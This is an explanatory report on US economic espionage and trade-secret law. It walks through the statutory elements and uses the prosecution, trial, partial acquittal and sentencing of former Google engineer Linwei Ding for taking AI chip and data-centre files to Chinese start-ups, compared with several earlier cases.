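# US economic espionage and trade-secret law against the theft of AI secrets

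## What US law says about stealing trade secrets

AI companies depend on hardware designs, software and model weights that they do not publish. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and Lyons (2026), a witness before the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed designs for the sixth generation among the secrets that the Google engineer Linwei Ding stole. The unpublished software includes programs that keep thousands of chips working together while a company trains a model. Model weights are the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that a computer adjusts step by step during training until the model performs well. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without having paid for the research, data or computing time behind it. The main US criminal statute against stealing such secrets is the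 Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers both commercial theft and theft for the benefit of a foreign government.

Patents and copyright are poorly suited to protecting AI secrets. A patent gives its owner exclusive rights for about 20 years, but the inventor has to publish how the invention works. A company that patented a training method would reveal it to rivals, and might never detect them using it inside their own data centres. Copyright covers source code but not the method it implements, so a competitor who writes new code for the same method does not necessarily infringe. It is doubtful that copyright covers weights at all, because US law requires a human author and no person chose the numbers. Trade-secret law requires neither an application nor publication. Protection begins as soon as the secret exists, but the law firm Steptoe warned in *Trade Secret Litigation Shows No Signs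 of Slowing* (2026) that an owner can lose it just as quickly.

Before 1996, no federal crime specifically covered the theft of a company's secrets. Prosecutors had the fraud statutes and the National Stolen Property Act, which is suited to tangible goods. A federal appeals court later held in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012) that stolen source code was not "goods" under that Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). The IT Law Wiki's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* gives as background to the new law that people could by then move vast amounts of information electronically with little risk of detection. The main concern was foreign business espionage, and the espionage crime in § 1831 was originally the statute's main provision, according to *§ 5.03 Analysis of the Act*. Congress also created a general crime of trade-secret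 theft in § 1832, which has no foreign element.

### What counts as a trade secret

Both crimes rest on one definition, in § 1839(3) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It takes in "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including designs, programs and codes, however the owner stores them. A chip layout or a file of weights is plainly the right kind of thing. The harder part is a set of conditions that judges in California and other western states put to jurors in the words of the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction from the region's federal appeals court:

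- The information is actually secret: people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Whether information counts as secret depends on whether it is generally known to people who could profit from it. Until 2016 the statute referred to "the public" instead, so it could be argued that a technique familiar to every engineer in an industry was still secret because the general public did not know it. Congress ruled out that argument by replacing "the public" with a reference to anyone else who could profit from disclosing or using the secret.

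Reasonable measures need not be perfect. The Congressional Research Service summarises a case about tyre-making machines at a Goodyear factory. The company had a fence and a security checkpoint, required visitors to get permission in advance and sign confidentiality agreements, and banned photographs. The appeals court held that a jury could find these measures reasonable, and added that a company need not withhold information about its machines from the employees who work with them. Prosecutors also do not have to prove that the secret never leaked.

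Under the model instruction, the skills and talents that employees develop at work are not trade secrets, but particular facts they learn there can be, even if they take those facts away only in memory. This distinction matters in AI research because people change jobs often. Much of the underlying science is public, but under the same instruction a compilation of public information can qualify if someone has combined it in a novel way. A training recipe made entirely of published techniques could therefore be a trade secret if the particular combination is valuable and rivals do not know it.

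### The two crimes

The U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage* and § 1832 describe the criminal acts in nearly the same words. A person commits them by stealing a secret or getting it through deception, by copying, downloading, uploading or sending it without authorisation, or by receiving it knowing that someone else took it. Copying alone is a crime because a thief can take information while its owner still has it. The two crimes differ in their penalties and in the state of mind that prosecutors must prove.

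| | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any kind | Economic |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent or knowledge | Intent |
| Harm to the owner | Not an element | Defendant intends or knows that the offence will injure the owner |
| Link to commerce | Not an element | Secret relates to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce |
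| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine, person | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Maximum fine, organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

The $250,000 limit is the general one for felonies in the U.S. Code's *§ 3571. Sentence of fine*, and for either crime a court may raise the fine to twice the gain or loss from the offence. For organisations, the secret's value includes the research and design costs they avoided. A company that avoided $200 million in development costs by using a stolen design could face a fine of three times that amount, $600 million, under either section, so the fixed amounts hardly matter for expensive technology. Courts must also order restitution to the victim.

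The commerce element in § 1832 once limited the statute to secrets in a product "produced for or placed in" commerce. Sergey Aleynikov, the defendant in the 2012 case, was a Goldman Sachs programmer who had copied the code of the bank's high-speed trading system. The court that overturned his stolen-property conviction also overturned his § 1832 conviction, because the bank used the system itself and had no plan to sell it. Congress rewrote the phrase later that year. Under the old wording, a thief who took an AI laboratory's in-house training software could have raised the same defence.

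Prosecutors must also show that the defendant acted "knowingly", and courts have disagreed about what the defendant has to know. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department's position is that the defendant only has to be aware that the information belongs to someone else and is off limits. A federal appeals court took much the same view in 2023 in *United States v. You*. But the trial judge in an earlier espionage case, against an engineer named Chung, required proof that the defendant knew the material was a trade secret.

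Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crime, and they are easier to prove in one respect. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, jurors may convict a defendant of attempt even if the information was not a trade secret, as long as the defendant reasonably believed it was. The same is true of conspiracy, but at least one other person must have joined the agreement and one of the conspirators must have done something to carry it out. The FBI can therefore run an undercover sale without handing over anything valuable. In 2002, judges on another appeals court wondered whether someone who sells public information, mistakenly believing it is secret, has taken a substantial step towards the crime, but they did not need to decide.

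The foreign beneficiary is what distinguishes § 1831. *Foreign government defined* (2022), the general definition in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, broadly covers "any government, faction, or body of insurgents" in a country with which the United States is at peace, whether or not the United States recognises it. A foreign instrumentality is any type of organisation, such as a company or an institute, that is "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy, servant, delegate or representative of a foreign government. A foreign address alone does not meet any of these definitions.

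The benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as economic, according to the House committee that reported the bill in 1996. It need never arrive, since the crime depends on what the defendant intended or knew. The comment attached to the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* appears stricter. It reserves the instruction for cases with evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated, and Ding's espionage convictions were later thrown out over this foreign element. Prosecutors need approval from senior Justice Department officials before they bring a § 1831 charge. The same requirement for § 1832 charges lapsed in 2001.

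### One engineer, different beneficiaries

Suppose an engineer at a California chip company downloads the full design of an unreleased AI chip to a personal drive a week before resigning. The company intends to sell the chip across the country. Only the design team can open the files, and everyone on the team has signed a confidentiality agreement. The engineer knows that nobody authorised the copy and that a competitor with the design would take sales from the company.

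If the engineer intends to give the design to a start-up in Texas, the crime is theft of trade secrets. The facts satisfy each element in the model instruction: the engineer intends to benefit someone other than the owner economically, the product is meant for interstate commerce, the engineer knows the theft will injure the owner, and the download was unauthorised. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Prosecutors could not charge economic espionage, because no foreign state is involved.

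Suppose instead that the intended recipient is a privately owned chip firm in Shenzhen. Section 1832 would apply in the same way. Under § 1831, prosecutors would have to prove that the Chinese government substantially owns, controls or sponsors the firm, or that the engineer intended or knew that the theft would benefit the government itself. Representative John Moolenaar and Senators John Cornyn and Tom Cotton want to remove that burden, and argued in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Cornyn, Cotton Introduce Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act* (2026) that no company in China is truly private. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act of 2026* (2026), would count any entity "domiciled in a covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) as a foreign instrumentality. Prosecutors could then charge the Shenzhen case as economic espionage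 without evidence of the firm's ties to the state. The bill's wording might also cover the Shanghai subsidiary of a European company, which is an odd result for a law about foreign governments. The bill dates from July 2026 and is not law.

If the recipient is a state-owned research institute, the engineer faces up to 15 years in prison under § 1831, and prosecutors no longer have to prove injury to the company or a link to commerce. Section 1832 applies as well if the engineer also intends the institute to profit from the design, and prosecutors can then charge both crimes, as they did with Ding. Only § 1831 applies if the recipient is a foreign air force that wants the chip for its missiles and has no commercial use for it, because § 1831 covers strategic benefit but § 1832 requires an economic one. If the engineer keeps the files as a souvenir and doesn't intend anyone to gain from them,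 the copying violates neither section, though it may be a serious breach of contract.

### Conduct abroad, secrecy in court and civil suits

Much of what follows such a theft happens overseas. Section 1837 extends the whole chapter to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation formed under US law, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. The engineer's download in California would satisfy the second condition, which courts in civil cases have read broadly. One court held that the domestic act need not be a complete theft, and another held that the defendant need not be the person who committed it. The chapter appears not to cover a foreigner who copies a secret from a server in a third country if no part of the offence takes place in the United States.

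A trial could destroy a trade secret by making it public, so § 1835 requires the judge to make whatever orders are needed to keep it confidential. If the judge orders disclosure, the government can appeal immediately, before the case ends. The owner can file a sealed statement explaining why the information should stay confidential, and does not lose protection by giving the information to prosecutors. § 1833 protects whistleblowers. An employee who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, cannot be prosecuted or sued for it under trade-secret law.

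For its first twenty years the Act gave victims no right to sue. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added one, in § 1836, and owners have used it heavily. Plaintiffs filed more than 1,500 trade-secret cases in federal district courts in 2025, a record, according to a count cited by Steptoe. An owner must sue within three years of when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it. The court can order the defendant to stop using the secret, but it cannot bar someone from taking a new job merely because of what that person knows. It can award the owner's losses plus any further gain to the defendant, or a reasonable royalty instead. For wilful and malicious conduct, it can also award up to twice that amount in additional damages, plus lawyers' fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can have federal officers seize the property holding the secret before the other side hears of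 the case, but a hearing must follow within seven days.

Civil plaintiffs need to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities, but they still have to prove every part of the definition of a trade secret. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC*, the Ninth Circuit threw out the whole judgment in July 2026 and ordered a new trial because the jury had been told that the defendant had to prove one of those parts. Three senior engineers had left Comet, which makes components for chip-manufacturing equipment, and taken thousands of confidential files to a rival, XP. Within nine days they had delivered complete designs and a development plan. XP had not released a product by the time of trial, so Comet asked for the research costs that XP had avoided. The jury awarded $20 million for those costs and another $20 million in punitive damages. The trial judge had told jurors that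 XP must prove the secrets were readily ascertainable, which is the rule in California's state law, but under the federal statute Comet had to prove that they were not. One of the three appeal judges dissented, finding the evidence so strong that the jury would probably have reached the same verdict anyway.

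## How Linwei Ding took Google's files and was convicted

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen living in California, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, particularly on making graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that most companies use to train AI models) run efficiently. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes most of what followed. Ding's job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models it supports. Google let him read the files for his work but did not allow him to take them.

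The employment agreement Ding signed required him to keep Google's confidential information secret, use it only for Google's benefit and keep no copies after he left. It also barred outside work in Google's lines of business. The day after he started, he signed a code of conduct that required every employee to help protect the company's trade secrets.

Google also had guards and cameras at its buildings, and employees needed a badge to enter. On its network, the company checked the identity of every device, required a second proof of identity at login, and logged file transfers. Software and analysts searched this information for suspicious patterns, such as an account logging in from one place while its owner's badge opened a door in another. Google also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China. At trial, the two sides disagreed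 about whether Google's security measures had been reasonable.

### Two start-ups in China

On May 21, 2022, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. He continued periodically until May 2, 2023, and Google's monitoring did not detect the copying during that time.

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young Chinese company that wanted to develop software to speed up AI work on GPUs. The emails showed that Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800), plus an annual bonus and shares. Ding flew to China at the end of October 2022 and stayed for nearly five months, during which he joined meetings to raise money for the company. On April 17, 2023, the chief executive told potential investors that Ding was the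 chief technology officer. Investors also heard that he owned 20% of the shares, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Ding did not tell Google about Rongshu.

In early 2023, while he was still uploading Google's files, Ding was already setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. By May 30, he had founded it and was its chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to develop a cluster management system, software that divides computing work among large numbers of chips and decides what runs first. Google's version of this software was part of the platform that Ding worked on.

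Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. It accepted Zhisuan, and in November 2023 one of its affiliates agreed to invest in return for 7% of the company. Four days after signing, Ding pitched Zhisuan in Beijing at the firm's Demo Day, which The Wire China called the highlight of its start-up camp. Five days later, he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's ten-thousand-processor computing platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The US government later sanctioned both Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

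The indictment's evidence about the Chinese government dates from November and December 2023. In mid-November Ding circulated a presentation, meant partly for investors, that cited national policies encouraging AI development. In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of many that China sponsors to attract researchers from abroad with salaries, research funds and laboratory space. Ding wrote that his product would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". An internal Zhisuan memo of December 14 listed government agencies and universities among the customers the company hoped to win.

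### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more Google files to a second personal account. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said on December 8 that he had wanted the files as a record of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He then signed an affidavit stating that he had searched all his devices and accounts and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of Google's non-public information.

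The affidavit was false. The files from 2022 and 2023 were still in his first account, and he did not mention them or either of his companies. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He sent his resignation on December 26, so he must have downloaded them after signing the affidavit. By the time he resigned, he had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

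Google discovered the earlier uploads only after it learned, on about December 29, that Ding had appeared in Beijing as the chief executive of Zhisuan. It cut off his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched the history of his network activity, where it found a year of uploads that had begun more than 19 months earlier and ended nearly eight months earlier. Security footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in early December when Ding was in China, including the day he signed the affidavit. The employee said Ding had asked for the favour. Google's staff collected his laptop and phone from his home on January 4, 2024. FBI agents searched the home two days later, before his flight, and obtained a warrant for the contents of both accounts the following week.

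### What the files contained

A grand jury indicted Ding on March 5, 2024, on four counts of theft of trade secrets. Two concerned designs for the fourth and sixth versions of Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The third covered its GPU systems and the fourth its cluster management software, as listed in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). In February 2025 a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier charges, rearranged and enlarged the list into seven categories:

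| | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| TPU | 1. The internal workings of the chip's four main components<br>2. The design and performance of the chips, and of the machines and larger systems built from them | 3. Programs that manage each chip, let chips communicate and share work among them |
| GPU | 4. The machines and systems that Google designed around chips it buys from another company | 5. Programs that let the chips communicate and share work among them |
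| SmartNIC (a network card) | 6. A component that moves large amounts of data across the network with little delay | 7. Programs that run Google's fast networking on the card |

The TPU's four components are a main processor, a second processor for calculations in which most values are zero, a connection to memory and a link to other TPUs. The links and the network card matter because training a large model takes thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and expensive processors sit idle if the data arrives late. The card, a SmartNIC, handles networking tasks that would otherwise occupy a server's main processor.

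The documents explained how to build and run the kind of data centre used to train AI models, but prosecutors did not describe any of the seven categories as model weights. A rival who obtained the documents would still have needed the chips, training data and money to train a model.

Published figures for how much Ding took vary, partly because they count different things. In March 2024 prosecutors alleged that he had uploaded more than 500 unique files of confidential information to his first account. In February 2025 they raised the number to more than 1,000 for the same account and period, without explaining the increase. The government's later total was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The US Department of Justice's figure of more than 2,000 pages covers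 confidential information "containing Google's AI trade secrets", so it probably leaves out files that were merely confidential. At trial, the prosecution relied on 105 documents.

### From four counts to fourteen

The superseding indictment charged Ding with both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each of the seven categories. For the seven new espionage counts, prosecutors also had to prove the foreign element in § 1831. They filed a second superseding indictment in September 2025, again with seven counts of each crime (MLex, *Former Google engineer faces new US indictment in AI trade theft case*, 2025).

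All 14 counts in the February 2025 version of the indictment cover the same period, from the start of June 2022 to April 17, 2023. That period fits the theft charges well, since Ding was uploading files and working with Rongshu during those months. It fits the espionage charges less well, because the investor presentation, the talent application and the memo about government customers all date from November and December 2023, at least seven months after the period ended. The judge later acquitted Ding of espionage largely because of this gap.

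### The trial

The trial opened in San Francisco on January 12, 2026, before Judge Vince Chhabria. A month earlier, Chhabria had allowed Adam Segal, the government's expert on China, to explain China's government, economy and policies to the jury but limited what he could say about Ding, according to MLex's *US judge partially limits testimony from government expert* (2025).

Prosecutors said Ding had exaggerated his credentials to investors and claimed to be one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers. They also linked the timing of his uploads to his work for the start-ups. He took about 50 of the trade-secret documents around the time he joined Rongshu and a second batch around the time he founded Zhisuan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In closing arguments, prosecutor Molly Priedeman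 said Ding would upload more documents when investors asked for technical details. Government experts testified that the files would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build.

The defence argued first that the documents were not trade secrets. Ding's lawyers attacked each part of the legal definition:

- **Secrecy.** Google had already published much of the technology in its patents, they said.
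- **Reasonable measures.** More than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents. Some carried no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked a cartoon "Confidential". "No one seemed to know what the system was," the defence lawyer Grant Fondo said of the labels, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).
- **Economic value.** His colleague Lora Krsulich compared each document to one piece of a puzzle. The value, she argued, lay in the billions of dollars that Google had spent on building the data centres. A technical expert for the defence testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that they were worth little to competitors, as reported by Eslinger (2026), in *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told*.

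The most awkward fact for the prosecution was probably that 160,000 people had access to the files. Prosecutors had stated in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them, which is hard to reconcile with that number. But the law requires only reasonable measures to protect secrecy, and every Google employee had signed a confidentiality agreement. Ding's own pitch counted against the argument about value, because it presented knowledge of Google's platform as a main reason to invest. Founders often exaggerate, so the pitch is weak evidence of what the documents could do, though it is better evidence of what Ding thought they were worth.

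Fondo, for the defence, also told the jury that Ding "never used" the files and "never transferred them", and accused the government of asking jurors to speculate about what Ding might have done. Since copying alone is enough for either crime, this argument could help Ding only by raising doubt about his intent. On the theft counts, prosecutors could point to his job at Rongshu and his founding of Zhisuan as evidence of intent. On the espionage counts, they told the jury that Ding had meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and to work with them on custom AI chips.

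On January 29, 2026, after deliberating for about three hours, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The FBI called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI. Chhabria let Ding, then 38, remain free until sentencing because he did not consider him likely to flee.

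The jury did not accept all of the prosecution's allegations. The verdict form required jurors to mark which documents were trade secrets that Ding had stolen, and his lawyers later wrote that the jury had not found 97 of 112 alleged secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). That would leave 15, which was evidently enough for seven theft convictions because each count covered a whole category of documents. The lawyers blamed the "overambitious scope" of the prosecution and asked Chhabria for an acquittal or a new trial.

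In June 2026 Chhabria rejected a separate claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Eslinger, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*, 2026). Two weeks later he upheld the theft convictions, writing that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). Chhabria put off deciding whether the government had also proved that Ding intended to benefit China's government.

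## Why the judge set aside the espionage convictions

In June 2025, seven months before the trial, Chhabria refused to dismiss the espionage counts. Ding's lawyers had argued that § 1831 applies only if a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria replied that the section has "espionage" in its title but its text requires no such involvement, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). His reading is broader than the one in the comment on the Ninth Circuit's model instruction. He also held that a defendant need not have disclosed the secrets to anyone, because intent or knowledge is enough.

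Ding's lawyers also argued that prosecutors had not properly alleged that he intended to benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria disagreed because of the Zhisuan memo about government customers, which described talks with public universities and municipal governments. An intent to provide services directly to government bodies would satisfy the statute. Chhabria was more doubtful about the theory that Ding knew of China's AI policies and wanted to advance them, because the benefit has to go to the government and not just to China as a country. He wrote that it "seems dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the state "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing".

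A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true. After a trial, the judge looks at the evidence and can enter a judgment of acquittal only if no reasonable jury could have convicted on it. On August 20, 2026, Chhabria entered a judgment of acquittal on all seven espionage counts.

### The theft came before the government contacts

Section 1831 requires the defendant to have a particular state of mind at the time of the theft. An engineer who steals a design for a private start-up, and only later thinks of offering it to a foreign government, has committed theft of trade secrets but not economic espionage. The government's case against Ding had this problem, because the charged thefts ended in spring 2023 and the evidence about the Chinese state dated from that September onward.

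According to The Wire China's account of the trial, Ding dealt mainly with private businesses while he was uploading the files. A recruiter introduced him to six Chinese companies without success before Rongshu, a company backed by the payments company Ant Group, took an interest. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal document library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. In April 2023 he and Yuan pitched to three investment firms, which all turned them down.

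State bodies became prominent in the autumn, after Ding had left Rongshu and was working independently. In early November he reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the founder of MiraclePlus also took part. The next day he met officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan signed an agreement with a university in Sichuan to apply jointly for national and provincial research projects, and its Demo Day slides listed the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon as a prospective customer.

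Prosecutors argued that Ding had intended to work with state bodies from the start. In June 2026, prosecutor Casey Boome told Chhabria that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan "as far back as May 2022", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. At a hearing in May, Boome had said it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. Chhabria called that inference "too great a leap".

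Boome's argument had some basis, because juries often infer intent from later conduct and a judge reviewing a guilty verdict has to read the evidence in the prosecution's favour. But that inference gets weaker as circumstances change. In May 2022 Ding was interviewing for a job at someone else's company. He and Yuan did not choose the name Zhisuan until about March 2023, when it was still a project they were working on together. The approaches to state bodies came after failed fundraising, Ding's departure from Rongshu and his admission to MiraclePlus. That sequence suggests a founder looking for money and customers wherever he could find them, and it is weak evidence of what he wanted a year earlier.

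### Was the December download a new theft?

The other way to close the gap between the theft and the intent was to find a later theft. In December 2023 Ding downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own laptop. He was courting state bodies by then, so if the download was itself a theft, he would have had the intent when he committed it.

At the May hearing, Chhabria said he did not see how "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium" could be theft, Courthouse News reported. He accepted that prosecutors could have charged each upload separately, because each took different information, but the download took nothing new from Google.

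The statute gives prosecutors some support because it lists downloading and copying without authorisation alongside stealing, and Google had authorised neither this copy nor the first. Roland Chang, another prosecutor, made roughly that argument in May, when he described the uploads and the download as "two separate instances of the same crime". In June Chhabria said that Ding had completed the crime in April, and asked how the December download could be the same crime. The government's description had changed by then, and Molly Priedeman replied that the uploads and the download were "different means of committing the same crime", with the same secrets, scheme and goal, in one continuing course of conduct.

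The prosecution also had a problem unrelated to the statute, because it had not told the jury that the December download was a theft of trade secrets. Chhabria said he did not think prosecutors could persuade him otherwise. Grant Fondo, for the defence, said they could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences". This may be the most useful detail in the case for other prosecutors, since a different closing argument would at least have forced the judge to decide whether copying stolen files again is a new offence.

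In early December, Ding had uploaded 66 more files from his work computer, which first alerted Google. The objection about copying the same material twice might not have applied to those files, but some of them concerned Google employees, and the espionage counts rested on the technical documents he had taken earlier.

### Making money from a government

Chhabria also found no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding intended to give the trade secrets to anyone in it. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

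Ding's own statement to FBI agents is consistent with that view. When they searched his home, he told them that he took notes on confidential material "only for my career". Chhabria kept the interview out of the trial because the agents had not read Ding his rights, even though he could not reasonably have believed he was free to leave.

The order also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) draws two lessons for the defence: timing and a defendant's ineptitude can each undermine proof of intent. Ineptitude is not a defence in itself, because a clumsy thief can still intend to help a government. It matters more when prosecutors try to prove knowledge instead of intent. They will struggle to show that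 a defendant *knew* the theft would benefit a government if he had no working product and little prospect of building one.

The remark about making money is harder to defend than the timing argument. A government that buys a computing platform normally gets something useful, and the seller knows it. Chhabria had accepted in 2025 that a plan to serve government bodies could satisfy the statute. If a profit motive defeated the charge, an engineer could steal a chip design, sell it to a state-owned laboratory and escape § 1831 by claiming to have done it for the money. Other courts need not read the remark that broadly, because the timing problem was enough for acquittal and a trial judge's ruling does not bind them anyway.

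Prosecutors did not have to prove that Ding was working for China. Under the 2025 ruling, an engineer with no contact with any official could still commit economic espionage by stealing a secret to benefit a foreign government. Some coverage made the decision to set aside the convictions sound narrower than it was. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, for example, gave the reason as a failure to prove that Ding was working for China.

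### What stronger evidence looks like

Prosecutors failed to prove espionage against Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, even though she had a closer connection to the Chinese state than Ding did. During a long medical leave, she sought work with Sun Kaisens, a Chinese company that developed telecommunications technology for the country's armed forces, according to the appeals court in *United States v. Jin* (2013). In February 2007, days before she was due to fly to China on a one-way ticket, she downloaded thousands of internal documents about a Motorola mobile phone system. Customs agents stopped her at the airport in Chicago.

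Judge Ruben Castillo, who tried Jin without a jury, convicted her of theft in 2012 and acquitted her of espionage. He thought there was plenty of speculation that the Chinese government might have benefited, but not proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Jin was dealing with a military supplier before she took the files, so timing was not the problem. Prosecutors lacked proof that she meant those particular documents to help the military, or knew that they would.

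Prosecutors had better evidence against Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric in New York State who specialised in turbine seals. Zheng hid company files inside the code of a digital photograph of a sunset and emailed it to himself. He and a business partner in China ran two companies that developed turbine parts. Prosecutors alleged that the companies received support from the Chinese government and worked with officials on turbine research agreements with state-owned institutions. A jury convicted Zheng in 2022 of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the conviction in 2024.

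Zheng's dealings with the state overlapped with the thefts and concerned the same technology. Neither Jin's case nor Ding's had both features. The conspiracy charge also helped the prosecutors in Zheng's case, because a conspiracy is an agreement that can last for years, whereas the counts against Ding depended on his intent when he took the files. A conspiracy charge against Ding would have required a partner who had agreed to the theft, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone.

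A written contract with a state-owned buyer is stronger evidence still. Walter Liew, a California engineer, recruited DuPont employees to steal the company's process for making a white pigment. He allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million to supply it to Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and its subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). Liew went to prison, but the case against the buyers took far longer, partly because they spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly served them with a summons and claiming immunity as arms of a foreign state. Their trial began in July 2026, and the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges within a week without giving a reason. Even when there is a state-owned buyer, prosecutors may find the engineer much easier to punish.

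### One day less than a year

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding on the seven remaining counts to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine, evidently because one of them misplaced a zero. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives $25,000. Miller's figure is perhaps safer because it comes from a specialist legal news service that followed the case closely.

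The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, recommend longer terms for theft as the loss increases, and they count intended losses as well as actual ones. Ding's lawyers said that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he meant to cause it financial harm, which would put the recommended range at zero to six months. They cited Chhabria's own finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground, a weakness that had already helped him on the espionage counts.

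The sentence may have been set one day short of a year more because of immigration law than to reduce Ding's time in prison. Under US immigration law, a theft offence with a sentence of at least one year can count as an "aggravated felony", which leaves a non-citizen with very few defences against deportation. Ding could have been released sooner with a sentence of a year and a day, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only if their sentence is longer than a year. He may still face deportation on other grounds.

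His term is short beside those of other engineers:

| Defendant | Convicted of | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Walter Liew | Economic espionage, among other crimes | 15 years |
| Hanjuan Jin | Theft of trade secrets | 4 years |
| Chenguang Gong | Theft of trade secrets (one count) | 46 months |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | 24 months |
| Linwei Ding | Theft of trade secrets (seven counts) | 12 months less a day |

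Jin received a sentence twice as long as Zheng's even though her judge had acquitted her of espionage. The higher maximum in § 1831 evidently does not determine how long people serve.

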